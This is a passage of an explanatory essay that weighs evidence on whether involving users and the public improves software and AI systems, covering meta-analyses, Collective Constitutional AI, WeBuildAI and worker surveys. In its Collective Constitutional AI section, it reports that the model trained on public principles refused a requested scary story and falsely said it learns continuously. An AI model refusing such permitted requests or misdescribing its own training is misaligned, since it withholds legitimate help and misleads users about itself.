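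In *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, Harris and Weistroffer (2009) counted all but one of the studies they reviewed as positive. In *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) reported that 92% of the correlations they collected were positive. In the manuscript of Bano and Zowghi's review, the abstract lists 52 positive studies, 12 negative and 23 uncertain, but the body lists 59, 7 and 21.

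| Review | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ives and Olson | 22 | 36% positive |
| Cavaye | 19 | 37% positive |
| Hwang and Thorn | 25 | Moderate correlations with four measures of success |
| He and King | 82 | Small to moderate benefit, mainly to attitudes and behaviour |
| Harris and Weistroffer | 28 | 27 positive |
| Abelein and colleagues | 86 | 123 of 133 correlations positive |
| Bano and Zowghi | 87 | 60% or 68% positive, depending on which totals are right |

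These seven reviews share many studies, so they aren't independent evidence. Bano and Zowghi, for example, found 29 of their 87 studies by checking the reference lists of three earlier reviews.

### Why the counts differ

Abelein and colleagues counted only statistically significant correlations, those unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real relationship. Their 92% therefore leaves out studies that found nothing clear, and it could come from a body of research very similar to the one behind the 37% in Cavaye's review. In a hypothetical set of 100 studies, 37 find a significant positive correlation, 3 find a significant negative one, and 60 find neither. Counting all 100 gives 37% positive, while counting only the significant results gives 37 out of 40, or 92.5%.

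The 92% is still some evidence that involving users is related to success, because if there were no relationship, chance alone should produce about as many significant negative correlations as positive ones. But it doesn't show how strong the relationship is or how often researchers find none. In *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, the full version of the study, Abelein and Paech (2013) explain that they excluded 12 survey papers without usable correlations. When they couldn't find a paper that an earlier review cited, they entered its correlation as 1 or −1, which is enough to count positive and negative results but not to estimate the size of an effect.

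Reviewers also differ in what they accept as a positive result. Harris and Weistroffer accepted each study's own conclusions. One study they reviewed, by Saleem, included a laboratory experiment in which 60 students had either a large or a small say in developing a statistics program. On three measures of acceptance, differences at least as big as those between the two groups would arise by chance 20%, 71% and 89% of the time. Harris and Weistroffer nevertheless report that the experiment supported the idea that participation increases acceptance. Saleem's separate survey of 64 organisations did support that idea, but the experiment clearly showed only that, among students with little say, those who knew more about the subject were less willing to accept the program.

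### Counting studies and estimating an effect

Even a count that includes every study can mislead, because small studies often miss a real effect. In a survey of 50 users, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

| Invented survey | Correlation between participation and success | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | No |
| B | 0.15 | No |
| C | 0.20 | No |
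| D | 0.25 | No |
| E | 0.30 | Yes |

Only one in five of the studies is positive, but a meta-analysis of the same surveys gives an average correlation of 0.20 between user participation and success. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32, so chance is a poor explanation. But the relationship is weak, since differences in participation account for only 4% of the variation in success.

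Counting significant results can also exaggerate an effect. In a survey of 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant and count as a full vote, even though the effect would be too small to notice in practice.

This probably explains part of the disagreement between the early counts and Hwang and Thorn's meta-analysis, which covers some of the same years. The figures of 36% and 37% are weaker evidence against involving users than they look. Harris and Weistroffer also suggest that systems have become more complex and developers have learned to involve users more effectively. Both explanations could be true. The averages from the two meta-analyses are a better guide to the size of the effect, but averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the studies share.

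### What user satisfaction leaves out

One such mistake may be relying on users' satisfaction to measure success. Of the 86 studies that Abelein and colleagues used, 50 measured satisfaction, 18 measured how much people used the system, 17 measured its quality, and only 8 looked at whether the project kept to its schedule and budget. The results for schedules and budgets varied widely, with correlations from −0.47 to 0.51.

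People may like a system more because they helped make it, whether or not it is any good. Harris and Weistroffer describe an experiment by Lawrence and others in which 180 students used forecasting software. The students changed 15.6% of its forecasts when they could adapt the software to their own tastes, compared with 36.6% when they couldn't. The researchers took the lower rate as a sign that participation made people more satisfied. But in about half the cases, the students had chosen forecasting methods that were far from the most accurate. Similarly, a caseworker who chose a fraud model's settings might trust its flags more and check them less, even if her settings had made the model worse.

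Users' answers about their own participation may also be unreliable. In another study in the same review, Foster and Franz asked both users and systems analysts how much the users had been involved. The users rated their involvement higher than the analysts did. Users who reported heavy involvement also tended to accept the system, but the analysts' ratings of users' involvement did not correlate with acceptance. The analysts may not have noticed what users had contributed, or people who like a system may remember having had more to do with it.

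A study by Lynch and Gregor used sales as a tougher test of success. They looked at 38 programs that help farmers make decisions, and interviewed mainly managers and developers. Users had influenced the design of all but one of the programs that sold well, but had played little or no part in designing those that sold badly. More than half of the poor sellers worked reasonably well technically. This is some of the most relevant evidence here for the claim about missed benefits, since a working program does farmers no good if they don't want it. However, the people interviewed already knew which programs had sold well, which may have affected how much influence they remembered users having.

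### Well-run projects that also involve users

Projects that involve users may succeed for some other reason. A company with a capable manager and a generous budget is more likely to hold workshops with its staff, and more likely to produce good software even without the workshops. Researchers call the manager and the budget confounders because they affect both user involvement and the project's success.

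Suppose 100 projects are well run and 100 are badly run. Well-run projects succeed 70% of the time and badly run ones 30% of the time, whether or not they involve users. But 80 of the well-run projects involve users, compared with 20 of the badly run ones.

| | Successes among projects that involve users | Successes among projects that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Badly run | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
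| All projects | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

Involving users makes no difference to the success rate, but a researcher who sees only the last row will conclude that it raises the rate from 38% to 62%.

Some evidence suggests that something like this happens. Abelein and Paech found nine studies in which organisational factors, such as support from senior managers, were correlated with system success. In three others, these factors were correlated with more participation or better communication with users. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show which factor influences the other, and say that they used the direction each study assumed. *Information System Success*, another meta-analysis, includes senior managers' support in the same statistical model as user participation, which is a sensible way to deal with one confounder but can't deal with unmeasured ones.

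The results also seem to depend on the type of study. By Bano and Zowghi's count, about two-thirds of surveys (31 of 46) found a positive effect, compared with 40% of case studies. Case studies look more closely at how a project ran, so their findings may be more accurate. But researchers may choose to write case studies of projects that had trouble.

### Experiments on having a real say

Experiments can avoid confounding by assigning people to groups at random. Hunton and Beeler's *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (1997) describes a 19-month experiment that appears to test the view that consulting users changes little unless they have power to decide. It involved 516 accounting staff whose employer was introducing a new system. One group had no say, a second could give opinions only after others had made the decisions, and a third gave opinions that affected the decisions.

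Harris and Weistroffer report that the experiment measured how many payments to suppliers were late. Performance improved in every group, but about a quarter more among staff whose opinions had influence. Staff who gave opinions without having influence performed no better than those who gave none, although Hunton and Beeler report that their attitudes to the system improved more. If this is right, an organisation that consults staff but ignores their opinions may make them happier without getting a better system.

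There is reason to doubt the data. Hunton's university later concluded that he had fabricated data in two other papers, and Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) counted 31 retractions of his work. According to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*, the 25 articles that the association retracted were published between 1996 and 2013, a period that includes this experiment. The association's *Retraction of articles related to James E. Hunton* says that it found no evidence that his co-authors knew of the misconduct. This doesn't prove that he invented the data for the 1997 experiment, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Harris and Weistroffer's 28 studies include three of his experiments. Without those, 24 of the remaining 25 studies are positive, so their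 conclusion doesn't depend on his work.

A study by Kirsch and Beath points in the same direction, though it is a weaker kind of evidence. They interviewed 43 managers, project leaders and users from eight software projects. Projects tended to turn out well when users and developers shared a substantial part of the work. When users played only a minor role, their satisfaction seemed to depend on the developers' skill. Users who simply went along with the developers' suggestions weren't especially satisfied. With only eight projects, it's hard to know whether sharing the work made the difference.

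### What carries over to AI

The software research is most useful for predicting what happens when an organisation involves the people who operate an AI system. Caseworkers who help design a fraud model, for example, will probably like it and use it more. The research also supports the idea that users know things developers don't. Of the 87 studies Bano and Zowghi reviewed, 20 reported that involving users helped developers understand what users needed, and 16 reported that it led to a better system.

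It offers much less support for the claim about unanticipated failures. Only one of the 87 studies listed fewer failures at installation as a benefit. Others reported new problems, including misunderstandings between users and developers (seven studies) and conflicts over opinions and goals (five). Almost none of this research measures *q* from the earlier formula, the chance that asking people reveals a serious fault that the team would otherwise miss. A study can find that users are pleased with a system without checking whether involving them revealed such a fault.

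The bigger gap is that the research is about users, while many of the worst AI failures hurt decision subjects. Bano and Zowghi left the word "stakeholder" out of their search because not all stakeholders use the software. They mention a broader scheme by Eason, in which people affected by a system count as "tertiary" users, but few studies of accounting software would have had reason to include anyone like a benefits applicant. The interests of users and decision subjects can also conflict. In the earlier example, caseworkers preferred the quick screen although it led them to freeze more innocent people's payments, so the screen would look successful in a study that measured caseworkers' satisfaction.

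The software was also different. The studies in these reviews date from 2012 or earlier, and much of the software followed rules that people had written. A bookkeeper can spot a wrong rule for calculating overtime. A fraud model learns its rules from past cases, and a bias like the one against women in Amsterdam's pilot doesn't show in any single decision. Users' advice may therefore catch a smaller share of the faults in an AI model than in a payroll program, although it should be just as useful for the forms, letters and procedures around the model.

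### Patients in health research

Patients who advise on medical research are in some ways closer to decision subjects, because they don't run the study but it may shape the treatment that they or people like them receive. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research requires everyone it funds to involve patients or the public, so one might expect good evidence by now of what their involvement achieves.

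There is surprisingly little evidence about how involving patients affects health research. *Measuring impacts of patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE)* (Lammons, Buffardi and Marks, 2025) examined 27 reviews, which drew on studies in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Many of the studies didn't report what difference the patients had made. Those that did used so many different measures that Lammons and colleagues began with 37 categories of impact. Researchers mostly relied on asking the people involved afterwards what they thought had changed. People who gave their time to help, or who have to justify the expense to a funder, may not judge this impartially.

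The most common effects of involving patients were on the people taking part. Patients felt more empowered, and researchers understood them better. Studies also often reported changes to the early stages of research, when the question or the design can still be changed. Some effects were negative. Lammons and colleagues also warn that a requirement to involve patients can turn into box-ticking when researchers are short of time and money.

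The benefit of involving patients is easier to measure in recruitment, such as when they help rewrite an invitation letter and more people join the trial. But Lammons and colleagues caution that simple measures like recruitment leave out contributions that are harder to quantify. For instance, patients might persuade a team to measure tiredness as well as survival, which could make the trial much more useful without adding participants.

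Lammons and colleagues discussed their review with a panel of 12 members of the public. One definition of impact from that discussion was "the thing you haven't thought of before", which is very close to what *q* is meant to capture. A research team could measure this fairly easily. Before meeting any patients, it would write down every problem it expected and give the list to someone outside the project. Afterwards, an independent reviewer could check which of the patients' points were new, which of those the team acted on, and which turned out to matter. A welfare office could do the same before showing claimants a fraud model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on anyone's memory to know what the claimants had added.

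## Whether AI systems built with public input turn out better

Reviews of software and health research mostly compare projects that differ in many ways besides who took part. A better-controlled test is to build the same AI system twice, once with rules from the public and once with rules from its developers. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, to try this on a chatbot.

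### How about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the constitution. A model revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. It then writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, a grader model picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes that kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's staff compiled Claude's constitution themselves.

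To produce the public version, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of nonsense. Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275, removing duplicates, insults and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as that the AI should report crimes.

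Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement:

**consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees**

Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, 900 people support it and it scores 0.81. If 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with another statement, 904 people support it, but it scores only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the second statement would fail despite having more supporters.

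The researchers selected statements from the highest-scoring down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result had 75 principles, and about half its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. Statements about whether the common good should come before individual liberty were left out because the two groups disagreed about them.

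### How the two models compared

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the random seeds.

| Test | Model with public principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
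| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The points are Elo ratings, calculated from people's choices between two models' answers. A gap of 22 means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's principles about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic's earlier account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reported no significant difference.

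The bias test checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype when a passage doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For example, the passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The nine dimensions are age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Huang and colleagues show the scores in a chart without giving the figures, but Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". It was largest for disability and physical appearance.

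The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it's hard to say how much the bias scores would vary between training runs. The model with public principles was less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, a product of the same size, on only six of the nine dimensions. Claude Instant 1.2 also used Anthropic's principles, so other differences in training seem to affect bias too.

Public input didn't make the model's opinions more like the public's. Both models' answers to survey questions were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The model with public principles gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is roughly what the participants had asked for.

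Some of the public's principles had odd effects. One was to choose the "least scary" response, and the model refused to tell a scary story when someone asked for one. Another was to prefer responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said that it was learning continuously, while the other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers chose prompts that would bring out differences, so these examples show that rules from the public can also cause unanticipated failures, but not how often. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing how a chatbot would apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples next time.

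### Whether it mattered who wrote the principles

The experiment is good evidence that a different constitution produces a somewhat different model, but much weaker evidence that the public has to write the constitution. The two constitutions differed in content, length and tone, and Anthropic's was more repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times. An employee could easily have added a principle about disabled people, and the bias score for disability might have fallen just as far.

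Nobody at Anthropic had added a principle about disability. The researchers had started the voting with 21 example statements, and none mentioned disability either. Participants brought it up in three separate statements. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic argued that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and this looks like an example.

The public also had less to do with some of the other principles than the name "public constitution" suggests. At least nine of the researchers' 21 example statements ended up in it almost word for word, including the rule against racist and sexist remarks. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the result much, because participants added so many more statements. Still, researchers drafted some of the principles most likely to reduce bias, and the public approved them.

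To separate the effect of who writes a constitution from the effect of its wording, a company could ask several groups of employees and several groups of the public to write constitutions of the same length and style, then train a few models on each. It would also have to check whether the models follow their principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models follow particular principles. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. If so, the experiment may have understated the effect the public's principles can have.

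In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the experiment. Users may have received slightly better answers as a result, though the bias test can't show whether disabled users noticed a difference.

### A food charity's voting algorithm

People can also decide how an algorithm should make one trade-off. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose where each donation went, and on a busy day one person might handle more than 100. About 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more fairly, but sending more of it to poorer areas could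 mean longer drives.

Three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part, but the people who eat the food did not. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke for them. Nearly all the participants were white.

Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight ways, such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, and ten of them preferred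 the model the program had learned from their choices to the one they had written.

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Lee and colleagues asked participants how to divide 100 votes among the groups and used the average answer: 46 for the staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. This gave each staff member about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation.

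In the following invented example, everyone within a group agrees about where to send a carload of bread.

| Group | Votes | Points for a nearby pantry | Points for a poorer pantry further away | Points for a shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total (votes × points) | 100 | 111 | 108 | 81 |

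The nearby pantry gets the bread, although three of the four groups put the poorer pantry first. If each group had one vote, the poorer pantry would win with 6 points to 3 for each of the others. It would also win if the shelter were closed that day. The staff's 46 votes would then go to the nearby pantry and the other 54 to the poorer one, even though nobody had changed their mind about either pantry.

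The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options, not just the Borda rule, either has this problem or breaks another basic condition, such as that no single voter decides everything. So someone has to choose which flaws to accept, as well as how many votes each group gets.

### What the test on past donations showed

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the staff had made.

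| Measure | Staff | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients who got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure. Picking recipients at random would have spread donations still more evenly, with an inequality score of 32, but wouldn't have favoured poorer areas.

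These results are impressive for an algorithm, but they are little evidence of what participation added. The researchers compared the algorithm with busy people working from memory, and Lee and colleagues think the staff's choices were lopsided partly because staff tended to pick organisations they had recently used. Any program that checked all 380 organisations would avoid that. All the groups also gave a lot of weight to distance and need, so an expert working alone might have chosen similar weights. The researchers could have tested this by running an expert's weights on the same donations. The simulation also doesn't show whether the new recipients would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have agreed to deliver it.

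The interviews are better evidence that asking people was useful. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave as much weight to recipients' needs. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing only from volunteers who minded long drives. If staff had set the weights alone, they might have put short drives ahead of poorer recipients' needs, even though many volunteers were happy to drive further. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations.

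All the participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, but one volunteer also lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### OpenAI's survey on its model's rules

OpenAI also asked the public about its rules in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt on a sensitive subject and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the US. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec.

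People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and the model may have ranked popular answers highly whatever the rules said.

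Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company didn't check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This exercise was consultation, the fourth of the eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

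The exercise changed some wording in a document that affects hundreds of millions of users, so even a small improvement could matter a great deal. But OpenAI measured how well people's rankings matched its rules, not whether users were better off after it changed the rules.

### Agreement on words and disagreement on meaning

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants and took this as a sign that the public agrees on a good deal, but a study of a more varied group suggests otherwise. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and it came up in just 49% of answers.

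People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. They openly disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people may have left out values they took for granted. Two researchers who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

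The two results are compatible. Almost anyone will click "agree" on a statement that AI should tell the truth, including people who would want opposite answers to a question about vaccines. A vote on general principles can therefore produce a high consensus score without settling which answers the model should give. Voting on specific answers, as in OpenAI's survey, reveals more of these disagreements, but the developer still has to work out a general rule from the votes.

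### What averaging does to minorities

When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, they train a second model to predict those choices and use its scores as the reward signal. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about how to fill in a benefits form. Of these, 900 prefer a short summary, and the other 100, who struggle with official language, prefer a step-by-step guide. In the standard formula, the chance that someone prefers the summary is 1/(1 + e^−d), where *d* is the summary's lead in score. For that chance to be 90%, *d* must be about 2.2.

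After enough training, the chatbot may give the summary nearly every time, because the summary scores higher. The 10% of people in the sample who wanted the guide would then get it far less than 10% of the time.

A more representative sample wouldn't fix this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) adjusts training so that the people whose preferences count resemble the US adult population. That helps only groups underrepresented in the original sample. The paper's main test also can't show whether people who use the models are better off, because it relies on AI judges that use the 75 public principles to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions.

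Collective Constitutional AI gave minorities some protection, since a statement had to be popular in both of the groups identified from voting patterns. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is fair for any minority that wasn't one of those groups. If 50 people out of 1,000 strongly objected to a statement and were spread evenly across both groups, it could still score about 0.90. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, and they had no data on race. So it isn't known whether some demographic groups consistently lost.

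Majorities don't always neglect minorities. Most of the people who voted for the disability principle were presumably not disabled. But they had to think of disabled people as a group with particular needs, and they might not think of welfare claimants that way. Claimants' views on AI in the benefits system differ from other people's, and non-claimants are bad at guessing how.

### Ways to keep minority views

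When people divide money, a minority can receive its own share. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for choosing local projects, which citizens helped to design. Each voter gets a virtual budget, so if 100 voters share €100,000, each controls €1,000. Twenty parents can then pay for a €20,000 playground even if the other 80 voters would rather spend everything on roads. Many decisions about AI can't be divided like this. A welfare office can't easily apply one fraud threshold to the majority and another to everyone else.

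A chatbot has more room to accommodate disagreement, because it can give different people different answers. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each rule in a national AI constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested rule, the constitution would keep the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with a note of who supported it and why. The model might then describe both positions, use the majority's rule unless a particular setting calls for the minority's, or refer the question to a person. Anyone could see from the record if the same group kept ending up in the minority.

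There is little evidence that AI systems built with public input turn out better. Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether people with bad intentions could derail a public process for writing a chatbot's constitution. The constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens had bad intentions, as long as three-quarters of the decision-making committee had good ones. The simulation can't show whether real people would accept the compromises or find the resulting chatbot more useful.

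Others have suggested that many people could each contribute a small model to a larger system, and the models could vote, as models did for the food charity. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) provides some of the technology for this, but its researchers assembled and ran the system themselves.

### A trial in real use

*The Right to AI* (2025) suggests comparing participatory and non-participatory systems on outcomes such as fairness and trust. A food charity could do this cheaply. Each morning for six months, it would toss a coin to decide whether to use the weights its participants had chosen or weights from a logistics expert. It would then count how many deliveries no volunteer accepted, how much food the pantries turned away and how much they threw out. It should also ask the people who eat the food whether they could use what arrived. If the expert's weights did as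 well, the charity would know that the year of interviews had not improved deliveries, though it had given the charity trust and a better understanding of its volunteers.

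## Whether useful AI goes unbuilt because people are not asked

The food charity could compare two sets of weights because it already had an algorithm that used them. Researchers can't run a trial like that on a system that doesn't exist, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Some ask people what they want AI to do and check whether anyone is building it. Others examine a field that developers may have steered in the wrong direction, or a useful system that most developers had overlooked.

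Developers may have known what people wanted and not built it because it was too difficult or they saw no way to pay for it. So a gap between what people want and what developers build doesn't show that asking people would have closed it.

### What workers want AI to take over

The largest attempt to find such a gap is *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford University study by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025). Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people in those occupations do on a computer. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

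The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. When workers favoured automation, their most common reason (69%) was that it would free up time for more valuable work.

The researchers also asked 52 AI experts how well existing AI agents could do each task. Combining the two ratings gave four zones.

| Zone | Did workers want it automated? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
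|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

According to Stanford (2025), the R&D opportunity zone included monitoring budgets and creating production schedules. The first two rows add up to 56% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3, so "yes" must include some tasks with an average rating of 3 or lower.

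To see what developers were working on, the team looked at 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. They used a language model to match each company, based on its description, with whichever of the 844 tasks its product was meant for. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers had little desire for automation.

Those two zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so about 44% of the matches would have landed there if the start-ups had chosen tasks at random. The start-ups therefore seem indifferent to workers' wishes, which is less damning than favoring tasks workers don't want. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task.

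Start-ups' indifference would still be some evidence of missed opportunities, but the survey may exaggerate it. After the researchers allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings was between tasks, and the rest was between people rating the same task. The survey's totals suggest that seven or eight workers rated each task. With so few ratings, only about 30% of the variation in average scores would reflect the tasks, and the rest would depend on who happened to answer. Many borderline tasks are therefore probably in the wrong zone, which would make start-ups look more indifferent than they are. The researchers repeated the sorting with 238 tasks that had clearer ratings and got similar shares in each zone. This supports the overall picture, but it doesn't show where a borderline task belongs.

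Start-ups may also know what workers want but have other reasons to ignore it. The buyer of workplace software is usually the employer, who may most want to automate an expensive task that the staff enjoy. A start-up that interviewed the staff would learn their preferences but would still be selling to the employer.

### How far AI has moved since the survey

The experts' ratings are now out of date. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, lists follow-up work up to May 2026 but no second round of ratings. Other tests suggest that many tasks would change zones if experts rated them again. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a benchmark of remote-work projects. The best AI agent matched or beat human work on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% in the latest results.

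*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the Stanford survey and the closest thing to an update of it. It contains 130 tasks based on duties that workers had said they would like to hand over. A reporter's task, for example, involves checking several years of water-quality data against official guidance. The agent gets credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is right. In May 2026, the best of 36 set-ups, which used Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. Newer models have since done better, and UC Santa Barbara reports that Meta advertised its top score on the test when it launched Muse Spark 1.1. So at least one large developer now measures its models partly on work that people want automated.

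Li and colleagues point out that agents scored above 70% on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks chosen for their economic value, but below 40% on the harder half of the paper's own test. They take this to mean that AI still falls short on what workers most want. The gap could also arise because their test is harder, with messier files that sometimes contain conflicting information and no partial credit within a chain. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test agents on equally messy tasks drawn from duties that workers want to keep, and see whether they scored any higher.

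Better general-purpose agents also let some people get help with a task when no one has built a tool for it. In early 2025, a production planner who wanted help with schedules mostly had to wait for a company to make a product. Now she can describe the job to an agent and correct its mistakes, even if no developer ever asked her what she needed. Welfare claimants gain much less from this, since they still lack the office's records.

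### Why wanting a tool isn't the same as benefiting from it

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the Stanford ratings as a stand-in for workers' welfare when deciding how much each item in an AI benchmark should count. That is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes workers' welfare for everyone's. The Stanford survey included 11 people who interview applicants for government benefits. They were well placed to say which parts of the job are tedious, but the survey didn't include the applicants.

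Suppose the welfare office could build either a tool that drafts caseworkers' letters or one that finds people who aren't getting benefits they are owed. Caseworkers might rate the letter tool 5 out of 5, since it would save them an hour a day, and the benefits tool only 2, because every person it finds means another file to process. Claimants would probably prefer the benefits tool, and it could easily do more good.

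Workers may also reject a useful tool because they expect someone else to get the gains. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers conducted with the polling company Ipsos, 51% expected widespread use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly owners and executives. Only 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Some tasks in the red-light zone might well become green if a company promised to turn the time saved into shorter hours on full pay. Workers who give a task a low rating may therefore be objecting to the terms on which AI is introduced, and a developer who assumes they object to the tool itself could leave something useful unbuilt.

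The ratings also leave out how many people do each task and how much time it takes. Saving a million office workers ten minutes a week may do more good than automating a task that 500 specialists hate.

### Tools that exist in a less useful form

Asking people might also improve tools that developers would build anyway. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like when it helps with a task, using the same 171 tasks for both groups. Developers put more emphasis on making it polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical. Both groups wanted it to adapt to the person using it.

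This fits the claim that developers misjudge what people want, but the evidence is fairly weak. The developers came from a paid survey site, most worked in software, data or IT, and they described what they would aim for in a system for someone else's job. They might build something quite different after working with a real customer for a month. People can also say they want one thing and reward another. Workers in this survey asked for straightforwardness, but ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

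Ranjit and colleagues also found that the tasks most exposed to AI, as measured by patents, were more often those workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. If so, inventors may be doing slightly worse than the indifferent start-ups in the Stanford survey. But many patented inventions never become products.

### Sign-language AI and the people who sign

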